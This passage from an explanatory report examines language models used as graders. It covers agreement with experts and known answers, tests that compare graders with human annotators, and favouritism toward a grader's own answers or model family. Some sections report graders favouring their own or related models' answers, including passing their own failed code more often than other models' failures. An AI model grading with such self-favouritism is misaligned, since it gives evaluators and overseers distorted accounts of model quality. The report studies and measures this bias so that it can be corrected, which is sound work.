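For a grader that passes 96% of valid answers and 75% of invalid ones, the divisor is 0.21, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in g. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the number of labels needed for a correction to reliably reduce bias grows roughly as 2q ÷ (2q − 1)², where q is the grader's accuracy on valid and invalid answers alike. That comes to about 3 labels at 90% accuracy, 30 at 60% and 110 at 55%, though precise estimates take many more.

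### Testing whether a grader can replace a person

Before using a grader, organisers may want to test whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) offer such a test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one person's labels aside.
2. For each item, compare the grader's label and that person's label with the labels from everyone else.
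3. Count how often the grader matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the grader does.
4. Deduct an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more. It is 10 percentage points for crowd-workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The grader wins if its share is then significantly higher.
5. Repeat for each person. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

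The test returns a yes-or-no verdict and the average probability that the grader's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen person's. The allowance lets a grader pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts it would replace.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some prompt. Results varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape. Including four worked examples in the prompt improved nearly every grader, while combining several models did no better than giving one model examples. This supports putting effort into labels before adding graders.

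In many datasets, no group of people labelled every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for these datasets. It takes at least three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the grader's, and measures how agreement changes, using Krippendorff's alpha. The grader passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. Around 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. The test means little when people barely agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

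Passing either test doesn't show that a grader is fair to every subject. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has a method that can look for such unfairness. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, explain each score as a sum of separate effects:

underlying score = average + grader effect + subject effect + grader–subject effect.

The grader effect measures how harshly a grader scores. The grader–subject effect shows whether a grader favours a subject, such as itself. Researchers can add terms for answer length or question difficulty. For scores from 1 to 10, the statistical model also estimates the cut-off points between neighbouring scores, so the step from 7 to 8 need not equal the step from 3 to 4.

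The method needs a table of scores that identifies the grader and subject for each one, including some human scores if graders are to be compared with people. It estimates each effect and gives a range of plausible values. In one example, a researcher and a model grade the same 100 answers from two subjects, and a single analysis shows that the model is stricter than the researcher and that one subject is better than the other. The data are simulated, so the example does not test the method on real graders. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends assessing graders and subjects together because a grader's reliability has to be checked for each task. Without human scores, the analysis can show that one grader is stricter than another, but not which is right.

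### The reply from supporters of panels

Supporters of panels answer that good human labels are scarce and expensive. At the pay and speed in Mikhailov and colleagues' study, one comparison costs about $5, so having three people each label 100 comparisons for one task would cost $1,500. Experts cost more and may not be available again. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, uses expert evaluators and calls human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks, but concedes that extending the results to newer models becomes impractical once the organisers lose access to those experts. A panel of models can grade a new release the same day.

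Human labellers also disagree with one another. *EuroExec* acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. In the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 66% of MT-Bench comparisons, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49. Experts rating summaries differed by about half a point on a five-point scale. Adjusting a grader to match one small group of people may just replace the grader's preferences with theirs. Dorner and colleagues' limit also applies to people, so if crowd-workers are less accurate than the model being graded, their verdicts can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

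A panel can also help organisers choose which answers people should label when the budget is small. Lucas and colleagues' tool reports how widely the graders' scores vary, so a person can check the answers they disagree on. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar approach to reduce the cost of their correction. Organisers would still need people to label some randomly chosen answers, because disputed answers are not typical and checking only those would miss any mistakes the graders agree on.

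*VoirDire* uses another source of evidence, controlled edits that change superficial features of an answer. It gives less influence to the patterns in the graders' scores that respond to those edits. Compared with existing ways of combining graders, the method reduced scoring error by up to 26.8% and raised accuracy on pass-or-fail and pairwise tasks by up to 5.3 percentage points. The edits can only expose biases that someone has thought to test for, whereas a random sample of human labels can also reveal unexpected ones.

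## How often model graders match experts and known answers

How many human labels organisers need depends on how often the graders are right, which varies widely by task. Graders do best at choosing between answers to problems they can solve themselves. Their marks for university essays match examiners' marks only moderately, and when judging proposals for AI safety research, most have done no better than guessing.

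### Agreement with people's preferences

Early confidence in model graders came from tests on everyday chat. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and people chose the same answer in more than 80% of comparisons when ties were left out, about as often as two people did. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can predict which answer users will like, but much weaker evidence that it can identify the correct one, because people may like a wrong answer.

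Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that a grader should first ask whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people would like its style. People who compare hard answers in a hurry can forget this order and choose the longer or more plausible answer. In one of the paper's examples, two short derivations that read much the same calculate how much information a noisy channel can carry, but one gives the correct answer of 0.5 bits and the other gives 0.79.

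Model graders tested against both human preferences and known answers matched the human preferences much more often. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on 79.5% of MT-Bench pairs but picked the correct answer in 56.6% of JudgeBench pairs. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 69.0% and 33.1%.

Newer graders can struggle even to match people's preferences. For PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues had annotators compare answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve graders, matched 68.8% of the annotators' verdicts. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0%, partly because annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie. Gemini's lead over that baseline was clearer on macro-F1, which weights each possible verdict equally, with a score of 49.4 out of 100 against 28.3. A majority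 vote of the five best graders scored 48.9, slightly less than Gemini alone.

Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels. French annotators called 95.1% of the naturalness comparisons a tie, while Hindi annotators did so for only 2.5%. The answers differed between languages, but a gap that wide suggests the two groups used the tie option differently, and a model grader has no information about that difference.

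### Questions with known answers

To test correctness directly, Tan and colleagues collected difficult questions with checkable answers in four areas. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. This gave them 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer written in the same style. Each grader saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors. A grader that picked one answer at random and kept that choice in both orders would score 50% on average, while one that always chose the first answer shown would score zero. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of six graders got right.

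| Grader | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35.1 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 21.4 | 33.1 |

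These scores date from early 2025. Current models would probably do better, since Claude Opus improved so much between versions 4.6 and 5 on Ebadian and colleagues' flawed research plans. The pattern across subjects may last longer than the scores. Extra reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score by 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but by less than 5 on knowledge. Longer reasoning helps a grader find faulty steps but doesn'tSupply facts missing from its training.

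Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the same questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of them and graded 64.3% of the answer pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and graded 56.6% correctly. These results suggest that a model's grading is limited by what it can solve, although the two tasks are not equally hard, since a grader chooses between two answers and a solver has to produce one. The gap between grading and solving also varied by subject. GPT-4o was 16 points better at grading mathematics than at solving it, while Claude was 24 points worse at grading code than at writing it.

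In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals checked whether models' answers were correct. Without a reference answer, model graders agreed closely with these experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves.

Models seem to find their own mistakes especially hard to spot. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The other four graders they tested lost between 1 and 7 points. This is a reason for organisers not to let a model grade its own answers, even if the model doesn't favour those answers.

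Some older tests have become too easy to tell good graders apart. The best reward models, which developers train to score answers, reached 97% on the reasoning part of RewardBench. Tan and colleagues suspect that these models had trained on some of the same data, because the best of them reached only 64% on JudgeBench. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts and asks graders to choose the best of four answers, so guessing succeeds only about a quarter of the time.

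### University essays and expert scores

An essay has no answer key, so researchers usually compare a grader's marks with an examiner's. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study from 2026, did this for 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. The graders were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the essays and kept each model's best prompt. They averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to models with smaller errors on that sample. The table compares the combined marks with the official ones.

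| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap (out of 100) | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The kappa for Cambridge is close to what the researchers would expect between two human examiners, but the other two are lower. All three may be slightly too high, because they include the essays used to choose the prompts. The same models and prompts worked almost twice as well at one university as at another, so a panel may not work as well when it is reused elsewhere. The researchers could not tell whether the assignments, the students or the marking customs caused the difference.

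All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle. On average, they gave several points too few to essays that examiners had marked at 75, and several points too many to essays marked at 50. The spread of the models' marks was 47% to 82% of the spread of the official marks. Weighting the models by accuracy did not correct this, because they all had the same fault.

Even an accurate grader would show some of this narrowing. An essay with an official mark of 75 is more likely to have had a generous examiner than a harsh one, so a fairer mark would be a little lower on average. If two examiners' marks had a correlation of 0.6, marks without this luck would have about 77% of the spread of one examiner's marks (the square root of 0.6). Luck could account for the 82%, but not for Gemini's 47% on the Cambridge essays.

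If a panel narrows the range of its scores for AI models in the same way, the order of the models may stay the same, but the gaps between the best ones shrink, so their ranking depends more on chance. The graders also gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer or used a wider vocabulary, although these features had almost no relation to the examiners' marks. This bias could change the order, since some models write longer answers than others.

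Checking only the overall mark can miss errors on individual criteria. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes another study in which AI and human marks were fairly close on average for whole essays but differed considerably on individual criteria.

Model graders fare better against non-expert human graders than against experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, treated experts' scores as correct and measured how far other graders' scores were from them. On school essays, GPT-4.1's average error was 3% of the scale smaller than that of three administrative assistants. On answers about specialised biology, it was 1.5% of the scale smaller than that of three research assistants with little biology training, a difference that could be due to chance. The model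 also cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

This was a small pilot with only six people, and beating untrained graders is a modest achievement. The measure also favours graders that avoid high and low marks. A middling score is never very far from the expert's, so such a grader can have a small average error while failing to identify the best and worst answers.

### Proposals for AI safety research

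In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody knew which proposals would succeed, so the researchers used expert opinion as the standard.

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for.
2. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They came from a group of ten, with between six months and four years of experience in the field.
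3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and put them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92.

Before discussion, the experts preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. This rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on the final 92 pairs 77% of the time. The test therefore covers the cases on which experts are most likely to agree, and a grader would probably do worse on ordinary pairs.

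The nineteen models scored from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only just above that range. If all nineteen had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been roughly 40%. Fable 5 may still have had some real skill, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. It made a similar gain, from 46% to 58%, when it scored the proposals one at a time.

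Newer models did not reliably do better. The other eighteen models all scored within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5. These results suggest that graders do not improve at every task as models become more capable.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of error. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although the rubric told them not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. This is weak evidence, because the change amounts to about three pairs.

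The labels may also be at fault. In the first round, the researchers had about six minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Disagreement with the researchers might reflect either poor judgment by the model or a difference in taste.

Models have done much better when researchers measured their research skill by results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results on each problem with less than half the computing time, although the margin of error was wide. Choosing the next experiment on a fixed problem, with feedback after each one, differs from choosing which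 problem deserves attention. The strong result therefore doesn't show that a model can judge proposals, but it makes a general lack of research ability a less likely explanation for the low scores on TASTE.

### Consistent graders can still be wrong

Organisers sometimes test a grader by running it several times on the same answers. Identical scores show that the grader is stable, but it may be repeating the same errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open-weight models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated weakly with the average score from nine people (0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen), and Llama's scores were on average 23 points too high.

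Both graders are old and small, and the answers came from an even weaker model, so these correlations are weak evidence about current graders. But OpRaise found that much stronger graders were also consistent but made errors. When each model re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini repeated its mark exactly for 99%, Claude for 98% and GPT-5.4 for 84%. Averaging several runs of such a grader would hardly change its scores.

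Agreement between different graders can be just as misleading. Every pair of models in the essay study had a weighted kappa above 0.74, but the kappa between their combined marks and the examiners' ranged from 0.33 to 0.61. At least two of the three models chose the same degree class for more than 99% of the essays, so someone who saw only the votes would not know that the panel and the examiners at Manchester Metropolitan agreed on the class for barely a third of the essays.

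Graders' accuracy still needs to be checked when they explain their verdicts. In PRIMEAPE, graders often gave reasons supporting their verdicts even when people disagreed with them. Asking for reasons also didn't consistently bring the verdicts closer to people's preferences.

A grader that gives an answer the same score every time may still score it differently when the rubric changes. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, showed that graders become more lenient when a rule appears in a longer list. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the reply against 57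 rules, including that one.

A grader's verdicts contradict each other when one marks a reply as breaking a rule on a list and another marks it as complying with the whole list. These contradictions became more common in every model tested as the list grew. Training the models as graders and writing clearer rules helped, but telling them to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

The contradiction doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Checking rules one at a time could catch violations that a grader misses in a long list, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. If a grader wrongly reported a violation in 2% of its checks, and these errors were independent, checking 57 rules separately would produce at least one false alarm on 68% of faultless replies. Organisers need some human verdicts to tell whether a short rubric makes a grader too strict or a long one makes it too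 lenient.

### What rubrics and reference answers change

Adding detail to a rubric doesn't always make grading more accurate. Dev and colleagues compared several versions of the same rubrics. In one test, graders rated how far a chatbot had complied with a harmful request. GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with the original rubric, 24% when the researchers split it into weighted sub-criteria, and 44% when they had a model rewrite it in more detail. On school essays, the error was between 13% and 14% with all three versions.

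Splitting a task can still help a weaker grader. Some of the biology answers had to cover as many as 22 points. Checking these one at a time instead of all together reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16% of the scale, but did not reduce GPT-4.1's. Giving the graders on a mixed panel different instructions might therefore improve results, although their scores would then be harder to compare.

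A rubric helps most when the grader would otherwise have to guess the standard. On TASTE, Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' rubric and 60% with it. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and hurt others. Judging by their explanations, one reason is that the models often relied on crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what made a proposal good.

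Reference answers can help when a grader doesn't know the correct answer. The cheapest option is to have the grader write its own. On JudgeBench, a prompt that asked GPT-4o to do this before comparing two answers raised its score from 50.9% to 56.6%. Most of the gain came on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, while the score on coding fell slightly. The method helps little when the grader gets the question wrong, because it then compares both answers with a wrong reference. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, expert-written references largely removed the graders' disadvantage on questions they could not answer themselves.

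A grader may also rely too much on a reference solution. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by having five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and committees of models mark physics work. The graders were given no solution, a correct one or a false one. If a grader's marks follow the false solution, its good results with a correct one show that it can match an answer to a key, but not that it can assess the physics. This matters because real answer keys contain mistakes.

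Neither tool fully solves the problem for essays or research proposals. Organisers can give graders an example of a good essay, but a very different essay may be just as good.

### What result would settle the question

A convincing test would use new answers that no grader could have seen in training. At least three experts would judge each answer separately, with enough time to check it. Researchers would then compare each grader with an expert on the same answers, as the alternative annotator test does. They would need more data than most studies have collected. If experts agree with the labels 77% of the time and a grader agrees only 70% of the time, researchers need about 300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while TASTE has 92.

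The results should also be reported separately for good and bad answers, because a single accuracy figure can hide the agreeableness bias that Jain and colleagues found.

For research proposals, the best test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which produced more useful findings. This would be expensive, but it would show whether the models or the researchers judged better. If the models' choices predicted success better than the researchers' did, their low agreement with the researchers would no longer count against them. Changing the vote weights would not make the panel reliable if the models' choices were still close to chance.

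## Whether leaving out the model under test removes favouritism

A model that grades most answers accurately may still score its own too generously, which researchers call self-preference. Excluding a model from grading its own answers removes that vote, but other models from the same family still vote. Different graders then score different models, which can also distort the ranking.

### Telling favouritism from better answers

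A strong model may often prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so counting how often it does so isn't a reliable measure of favouritism. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of the other models' answers, but its answers also ranked first by a wide margin across all the graders. Qwen 3.8 27B put its own answer above only 18.8% of the others, yet still placed it slightly higher than the other graders did. *Play Favorites* (2025) criticises several earlier studies for confusing real differences in performance with bias.

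Researchers have found three main ways around the problem.

- **Keep the answer and change the grader.** Ansari and colleagues take the average rank that the other graders give an answer and subtract the rank that its author gives it. Everyone is ranking the same answer, so its quality cancels out.
- **Use faults that a program can check.** In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) look only at requirements that an answer fails. They compare how often a grader wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models.
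- **Compare equally good answers.** Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, pair answers that two outside models scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They then check how often a grader picks its own.

The first and third methods use other models to establish what score an answer deserves. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which also uses outside models as its standard, acknowledges that more capable models might give more accurate measurements. Only the second method uses a standard that model bias can't affect, but it works only for tasks such as code.

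### How strongly models favour their own answers

In the medical study, all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was not related to the quality of the models' answers. Removing the rubric left it almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. In simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

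Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Organisers still have reasons to hide names, since Margalit and colleagues found that visible names changed some models' scores, but hiding them does not replace recusal. The medical study has no human standard to compare the rankings with yet, because the doctors' review is incomplete. It shows that models rank their own answers higher than other graders do, but a model could sometimes be right to do so.

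Pombal and colleagues' results are harder to explain without favouritism, because programs had already established which answers failed. They tested twelve models on 177 programming problems and 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a ban on commas. On the programming problems, eight of the twelve were significantly more likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was about 20 to 1, although such mistakes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot, but GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups when the researchers grouped answers by how hard they were to grade. The effect was much weaker for the checkable instructions, where it was statistically significant for only two models.

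Not all models favour their own answers, however. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on 100 everyday questions. They counted how often each model chose its own answer regardless of which answer came first, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when comparing two other models' work. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Strong models appeared in all three groups, so a high capability tier does not guarantee fairness.

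The subtraction mainly corrects for graders whose choices change with the order of the answers. It doesn't fully remove the effect of a grader's general preferences. A model that writes detailed answers and prefers detail will often choose its own, even if it treats every model's detailed answers alike. That may explain part of the difference from the medical study, which compares graders on a fixed answer.

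*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found no significant average self-preference among ten graders once its analysis allowed the effect to differ between them, but the effect varied widely. For an organiser, this variation is an argument for recusal, because the alternative is to measure the size and direction of each grader's bias and repeat the work whenever a model changes.

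Changing the grading task can reduce self-preference, but it did not remove it in either of two studies. Yang and colleagues had four self-favouring models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when graders checked individual requirements than when they compared two answers directly.

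### Preference for the same model family

Leaving out the model under test would be enough if models favoured only their own answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*. They used models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no grader judged its own answers. Graders from each family compared all six pairs of candidate families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. A candidate got one point for a win in both orders and half a point if the verdict changed with the order.

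The next table shows each candidate's average support, as a percentage of the available points. The last two columns give two measures of family preference, in percentage points.

| Candidate | Support from its own family's grader | Support from the other three graders | Same candidate, different graders | Same grader, different candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
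| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The last column compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' strength, so it mostly shows which family writes the best answers. Qwen looks very biased, but its answers were the strongest, and graders from the other families also rated them highly. Yi's answers were the weakest, so the Yi grader could give them a large boost and still look fair, because they would only end up level with the rest.

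Comparing different graders on the same candidate removes that problem. In this comparison, every family received more support from its own grader than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points (6.7 on average). Part of each gap arises because the other graders favour their own families at the candidate's expense. Relative to an even 50%, the average boost from a family's own grader was about 5 points.

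The result hardly changed when the researchers allowed for answer length, similarity of style and the candidates' measured quality. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, allowing for their verdict did not reduce it either. The size of the lift is less certain than its direction, since the average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 versions of the analysis. Also, 55.4% of the graders' verdicts reversed when the order of the answers changed. Those reversals count as ties, so they may hide some family preference.

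These are small models from an older generation, but the medical study suggests that the problem persists in current ones. It included two models from each of four developers. Graders ranked answers from their own developer 1.27 places higher than graders from other developers did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average mixes a model's view of its own answer with its sibling's. Combining the two published averages gives a rough way to separate them. Let o be the number of places by which a model raises its own answer, and s the number by which its sibling raises it, both compared with the six unrelated graders. Then

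(o + s) ÷ 2 = 1.27 and o − s ÷ 7 = 1.22.

The second equation contains s ÷ 7 because the sibling is one of the seven graders whose average the researchers compared with the author's rank. The solution is o ≈ 1.39 and s ≈ 1.16, so a sibling favours an answer almost as much as its author does. With all eight graders voting, this favouritism improves an answer's average rank by (1.39 + 1.16) ÷ 8, or 0.32 places. Recusing only the author reduces the advantage to 1.16 ÷ 7, or 0.17 places, which is about half as large in this panel, provided both averages cover the same rankings.

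Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern on the programming problems. Eleven of the twelve graders were significantly more likely to pass failed code from their own model family than from unrelated models. For most of them the increase was between 4% and 70%, but GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the two Llama models graded their own family more harshly than others.

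### How much the panel's composition matters

A grader's preference of a few points for its own family can decide close comparisons. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across all four families with one in which one grader shared a family with one candidate. The two panels gave different results for 18.5% of pairs. Favouritism may not explain all of that difference, because these graders were unstable and a smaller panel is noisier. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results.

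Tier weights can make the problem worse. Suppose that A and B, the two top-tier models in the earlier five-model pool, come from the same developer. When A is under test, B has 1 of the 4 votes under equal voting but 3 of the 8 votes with weights of 3:2:1. If B gives A's answers 6.7 points of extra support, that adds 1.7 points to the consensus with equal votes and 2.5 with tier weights.

A mixed panel reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. On the programming problems, a majority vote of five models from different families cut GPT-5's ratio from 20 to 4, even though GPT-5 was still one of the voters. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found something similar for image captions. They used 12 models and 1.3 million scores, and put the scores on a common scale for each grader and then for each model that wrote captions. Every model favoured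 its own captions. A weighted panel of five brought the average bias close to zero and matched human ratings about as well as the best single grader.

A panel can also hide bias from its organisers. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five graders as their standard. GPT-oss-120B, one of the five, seemed not to favour its own answers. Against a majority vote that excluded its model family, it was at least 26% more likely to overrate its own answers. Organisers checking for favouritism should therefore compare each grader with a panel that contains no models from its family.

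### Why graders favour related answers

Models may favour their own answers because they recognise their own writing. On the programming problems, when the graders in Pombal and colleagues' study identified a failed solution as their own, they were 1.9 times as likely to pass it as one from an unrelated model. They were less likely to pass their own failed solutions when they didn't identify them as theirs. Recognition can't fully explain the bias, though, because showing the names in the medical study slightly weakened it.

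Graders may also favour answers from their own family because the text is more familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each token, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to a particular grader. Awuni and colleagues found that graders assigned, on average, about twice the probability to tokens in answers from their own family as to tokens in answers from other families. Graders also tended to support the answers they found more predictable. Allowing for predictability reduced the estimated same-family effect by 61% but did not eliminate it.

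The 61% is not the share of favouritism that predictability causes, because shared training might make a relative's answer both easier to predict and closer to the grader's standard for a good answer. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. Pombal and colleagues' results partly count against predictability as the explanation, since even among the most predictable quarter of programs, graders were about 1.5 times as likely to pass their own failures as other models'.

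Some apparent favouritism may also be a shared mistake, where one model approves another's false statement because it makes the same error.

### When a model learns from another developer's model

Developers often train new models on text that an existing model wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that when the existing model is used as a grader, it can favour the new model, which they call its student. They trained copies of the same small model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, and had those three models grade the copies' answers.

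Their score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher grades and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The next table gives the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Link between the grader and the model that wrote the training data | Excess win rate |
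|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One trained on the other's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, but it was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama students. The teachers could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small text classifier matched answers to the right student 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style reduced the excess from 17.5% to 9.0% in one comparison.

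This is a difficulty for any rule based on developers' names. Such a rule would treat a student from one company and its teacher from another as unrelated, and most developers don't publish enough about their training data for organisers to spot the connection. Koyama and colleagues found signs of the same problem among image models built on Qwen. These models, some of them by other developers, tended to favour one another's captions. Of the remedies Li and colleagues tested, adjusting the grader using a separate set of examples worked best, while telling it to avoid the bias did not help. On human-labelled comparisons, the adjustment reduced the gap between errors for and against GPT-4's students from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

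### How recusal rewards strict graders

Even when no grader has favourites, recusal gives strict graders the advantage described earlier. Suppose three models, A, B and C, give equally good answers, each worth 7 out of 10. As graders, A scores one point too low, B scores correctly and C scores one point too high.

| Grader | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 6 | 6 |
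| B | 7 | | 7 |
| C | 8 | 8 | |
| Plain average | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| After correcting for severity | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A comes first because its own low marks are left out of its score. The gap between two equally good models is the difference in their severity divided by the number of graders left for each answer. Here that is 2 ÷ 2 = 1 point. In a pool of twelve models it would be 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.18 points.

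Shifting each grader's scores so that all graders have the same average works in the example above, but it fails when the models differ in quality, because the best model never grades its own answers, which are the best ones. Suppose A's answer deserves 9, B's and C's deserve 6, and every grader scores accurately. A grades only the two weaker answers, so its average is 6, while B and C each average 7.5. The correction raises the scores A gives to B and C, as if A were a strict grader, and this shrinks A's lead from 3 points to 2.25.

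Estimating quality and severity together avoids this mistake. The simplest version assumes that

score = quality of the answer − severity of the grader.

In the table, A scores C's answer one point lower than B does, and B's answer two points lower than C does. Each comparison is between scores for the same answer, so only severity can explain the difference. If we set the average severity at zero, A's severity is 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. Adding each grader's severity back to its scores turns every entry into a 7. With real data, a computer finds the values that best fit all the scores.

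For scores on a short scale, psychologists use the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of summaries. If P(c) is the probability that a grader gives a score of c, the model assumes that

log(P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold(c).

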